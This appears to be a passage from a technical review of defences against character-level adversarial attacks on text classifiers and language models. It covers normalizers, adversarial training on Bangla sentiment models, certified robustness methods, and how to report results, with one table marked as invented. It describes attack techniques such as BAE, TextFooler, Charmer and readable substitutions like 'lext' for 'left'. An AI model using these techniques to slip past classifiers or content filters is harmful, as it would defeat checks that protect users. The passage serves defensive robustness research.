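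The normalizer did much worse against people who were trying to defeat it. Security specialists wrote 98 altered posts, working from their own knowledge in the first half of the session and with access to the normalizer's code in the second. The normalizer raised the classifiers' average score on these posts from 39.52% to 41.32%, equivalent to fewer than two more correct answers. Many of the posts contained typos or ordinary symbols in place of letters, such as "@" for "a", which it didn't repair. This improvement of 1.8 points is weak support for Bitton and colleagues' claim that the normalizer's gains are sufficient even against adaptive attackers.

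Pruthi and colleagues (2019) put a trained word recognition model in front of the classifier to deal with typos. Developers can train the model once and reuse it for many classifiers and tasks. It could in principle use the neighbouring words to decide whether "lext" means "left" or "next", which a program that checks one word at a time cannot do.

### Training on corrupted text

The classifiers that failed on invisible characters had already been trained on examples that people wrote to fool them, so training on one kind of difficult text doesn't necessarily protect a model against another.

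Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025), in *destroR*, compared several kinds of training on five Bangla sentiment classifiers. They trained one version of each classifier on paraphrases, another on back-translations (sentences translated into English and back), and a third on examples from all their attack families. They attacked every version with five methods on four datasets. The table gives the attack success rates, in percent.

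| Attack | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on all | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 56.2 | 54.8 | 51.7 | 54.2 |
| TextFooler | 33.5 | 32.0 | 30.9 | 32.1 |
| Back-translation | 22.9 | 20.9 | 20.7 | 21.5 |
| Paraphrase | 16.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 | 15.3 |
| One-hot word swap | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Training on all the attacks gave the lowest rate in every row, with one tie, but never beat the worst alternative by more than 4.5 points. Training on paraphrases was the least effective defence against paraphrases. Matching the training data to the attack therefore seems to matter little here.

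Ahmed and colleagues conclude that training on one attack also protects against others, but the table has no results for classifiers without this training. The closest comparison is a separate test of BanglaBERT before such training, in which paraphrases succeeded about 13% of the time and back-translations 14% to 18%. The rates were higher against the adversarially trained BanglaBERT models, at 16.3% and 23.4%. The word-swap attack's success rate fell from 26–31% to zero. Because the tests used different mixtures of data, they don't show whether training made the models better or worse against paraphrases. The researchers say they are still running the matched comparison.

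The choice of classifier mattered more than the choice of training data. BAE succeeded 64.2% of the time against the hardened BanglishBERT and 40.2% against the hardened MuRIL. Each model was trained only once, so small differences in results between training sets could be due to chance.

BAE's high rate may also partly reflect changes in the texts' meaning, which Ahmed and colleagues checked with automatic similarity but not human judges. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' English survey, people gave the original label to only 55.4% of the texts that BAE had altered. Even a Bangla classifier that agreed perfectly with human readers might therefore change its answer on many of BAE's texts.

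Ahmed and colleagues varied the kind of training text but not its corruption strength, so their results can't show whether training on light corruption protects against heavy corruption. To find out, a developer could train one copy of the model at each strength and test every copy at every strength. The strengths should include zero (clean text), because a model trained on heavy corruption may get worse at ordinary input. The developer should also check that people can still read the training text, because the model can only learn to guess between "left" and "right" if an instruction no longer contains enough information to distinguish them.

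### Guarantees up to a number of edits

Even if a trained model resists every attack in a test, a better search might still break it. Certification methods instead try to prove that no change up to a certain size can alter the model's answer. For a classifier f and an input x, a guarantee with radius r means that

f(x′) = f(x) for every text x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r

where d is a measure of distance, such as edit distance. Guaranteed accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and for which the guarantee holds at a given radius.

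Trying every possible text quickly becomes impractical. With 26 letters and a space, the 70-character driving instruction has about 3,700 versions one edit away and roughly seven million two edits away. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) avoids this search with a method called LipsLev, which calculates an upper limit, G, on how much one character edit can reduce the lead of the classifier's chosen label over another. If the lead is m, the guaranteed number of edits is m/G, rounded down. For example, a lead of 3.4 with a limit of 1 per edit guarantees the answer for up to three edits. The method keeps G small by limiting how much each layer's output can change when its input changes.

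The next table compares LipsLev's guaranteed accuracy with its accuracy under Charmer, the character-level attack that finds the most damaging positions. For each dataset, the table uses the model version with the highest guaranteed accuracy at two edits. The figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Under attack, 1 edit | Guaranteed, 1 edit | Under attack, 2 edits | Guaranteed, 2 edits |
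|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, news topics | 74.80 | 62.20 | 38.80 | 46.47 | 13.93 |
| SST-2, sentences from film reviews | 69.69 | 45.26 | 18.69 | 26.11 | 1.83 |
| Fake-News, real and fake articles | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 79.33 | 75.33 |
| IMDB, full film reviews | 69.57 | 61.17 | 28.73 | 52.20 | 6.80 |

The model's true worst-case accuracy lies between the two figures for each number of edits. For AG-News with two edits, it is between 13.93% and 46.47%. With one edit, testing every possible change was also feasible and gave an accuracy of 62.07%. Charmer had therefore found almost every harmful edit, and the guarantee of 38.80% was much lower because LipsLev's bound is conservative. The narrow gap on Fake-News is encouraging, but it was measured on only 50 articles.

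The guarantee comes with much lower accuracy on clean text. On SST-2, a model of the same type scored 86% to 89% without the limits on its layers and 63% to 67% with them. In another experiment, Abad Rocamora and colleagues penalized sensitivity to edits so heavily that the model gave nearly every text the same label. Its accuracy on clean text was only 56.2%. Its guaranteed accuracy was 55.7%, compared with 7.3% for the corresponding model with limited layers, because edits can't change an answer that doesn't depend on the text.

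LipsLev works on small convolutional networks that process one character at a time. It doesn't cover transformers, the type of model behind BERT and current language models, because it needs a limit on how much a small change to the input can affect the output. A standard transformer has no fixed limit of this kind, and nobody has a way to calculate one for transformers' tokenizers.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) requires less of the model. It repeatedly deletes random tokens from the text, classifies what remains and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, inserting, deleting or replacing a few tokens can't change it. The proportion of tokens deleted depends on the text's length, because longer texts can usually lose more tokens and still be classified. This guarantee holds with high probability, whereas LipsLev's is certain.

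Huang and colleagues report that the median guarantee covers up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts than that of earlier methods. For a text of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this corresponds to only four or five more edits, because each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by up to about ten million. The guarantee counts edits to tokens, so a single typo that splits "straight" into three unfamiliar tokens counts as three edits.

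*CluCERT* (2025) defines its guarantee by the number of words changed in a text whose word count stays the same. If the program treats each word as a unit, any number of typos in one word would count as one change. Splitting "straight" into "str aight" would fall outside the guarantee because it adds a word. Guarantees of "two edits" can therefore cover very different changes, so a tester should check the unit and permitted operations before comparing a guarantee with an attack.

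A larger guarantee can be undesirable because it covers changes in meaning as well as typos. Correcting "left" to "right" changes only one word, so a driving model that always ignored one changed word would also ignore the correction. The two words are four character edits apart, and "rift" is two edits from each. No model can guarantee the correct answer within two edits of both instructions, because "before turning rift" would need two different answers. The most any defence can guarantee for both instructions is one edit each.

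### Reporting a defence

A defence's effect at one perturbation strength is a poor guide to its effect at other strengths. The next table adds invented results for two defences to the measured success rates for overall reasoning on Alpamayo1.

| σ | No defence | Defence A (invented) | Defence B (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68.7% | 10% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 77.2% | 25% | 42% |
| 0.4 | 83.6% | 43% | 43% |
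| 0.7 | 86.7% | 80% | 44% |

Both defences would roughly match the published result at σ = 0.4. Defence A repairs light corruption well but almost stops working at the highest strength. Results under Defence B barely change with strength, as expected if it repaired nearly everything and the remaining failures came from the model's own variation. Running the same 100 tries on clean text with the defence on would test that explanation. A tester should therefore publish results for every strength tested, starting at zero, both with and without the defence.

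Testers should also report accuracy on clean text, with and without the defence. A classifier that always gives the same label has an attack success rate of zero, because no edit can change its correct answers. Even a useful defence can look better than it is if it makes the model fail on difficult clean inputs, because the success rate excludes inputs the model already gets wrong. Reporting accuracy under attack as well avoids this problem. For outputs with no known correct answer, such as the driving model's reasoning, the tester should compare the outputs for corrupted and clean text after both texts have passed through the defence, and check separately whether the defence changes the output on clean text.

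The tester also needs to repeat the readability check on the attacks that still succeed. A corrector removes many legible corruptions, so the surviving texts may be much harder to read than the average text at the same strength. If people can't read them either, raising the strength further reveals little about the model. At least one test should then use changes designed to get past the defence, such as "lext" for "left", because these can succeed and stay readable at strengths where random corruption fails.
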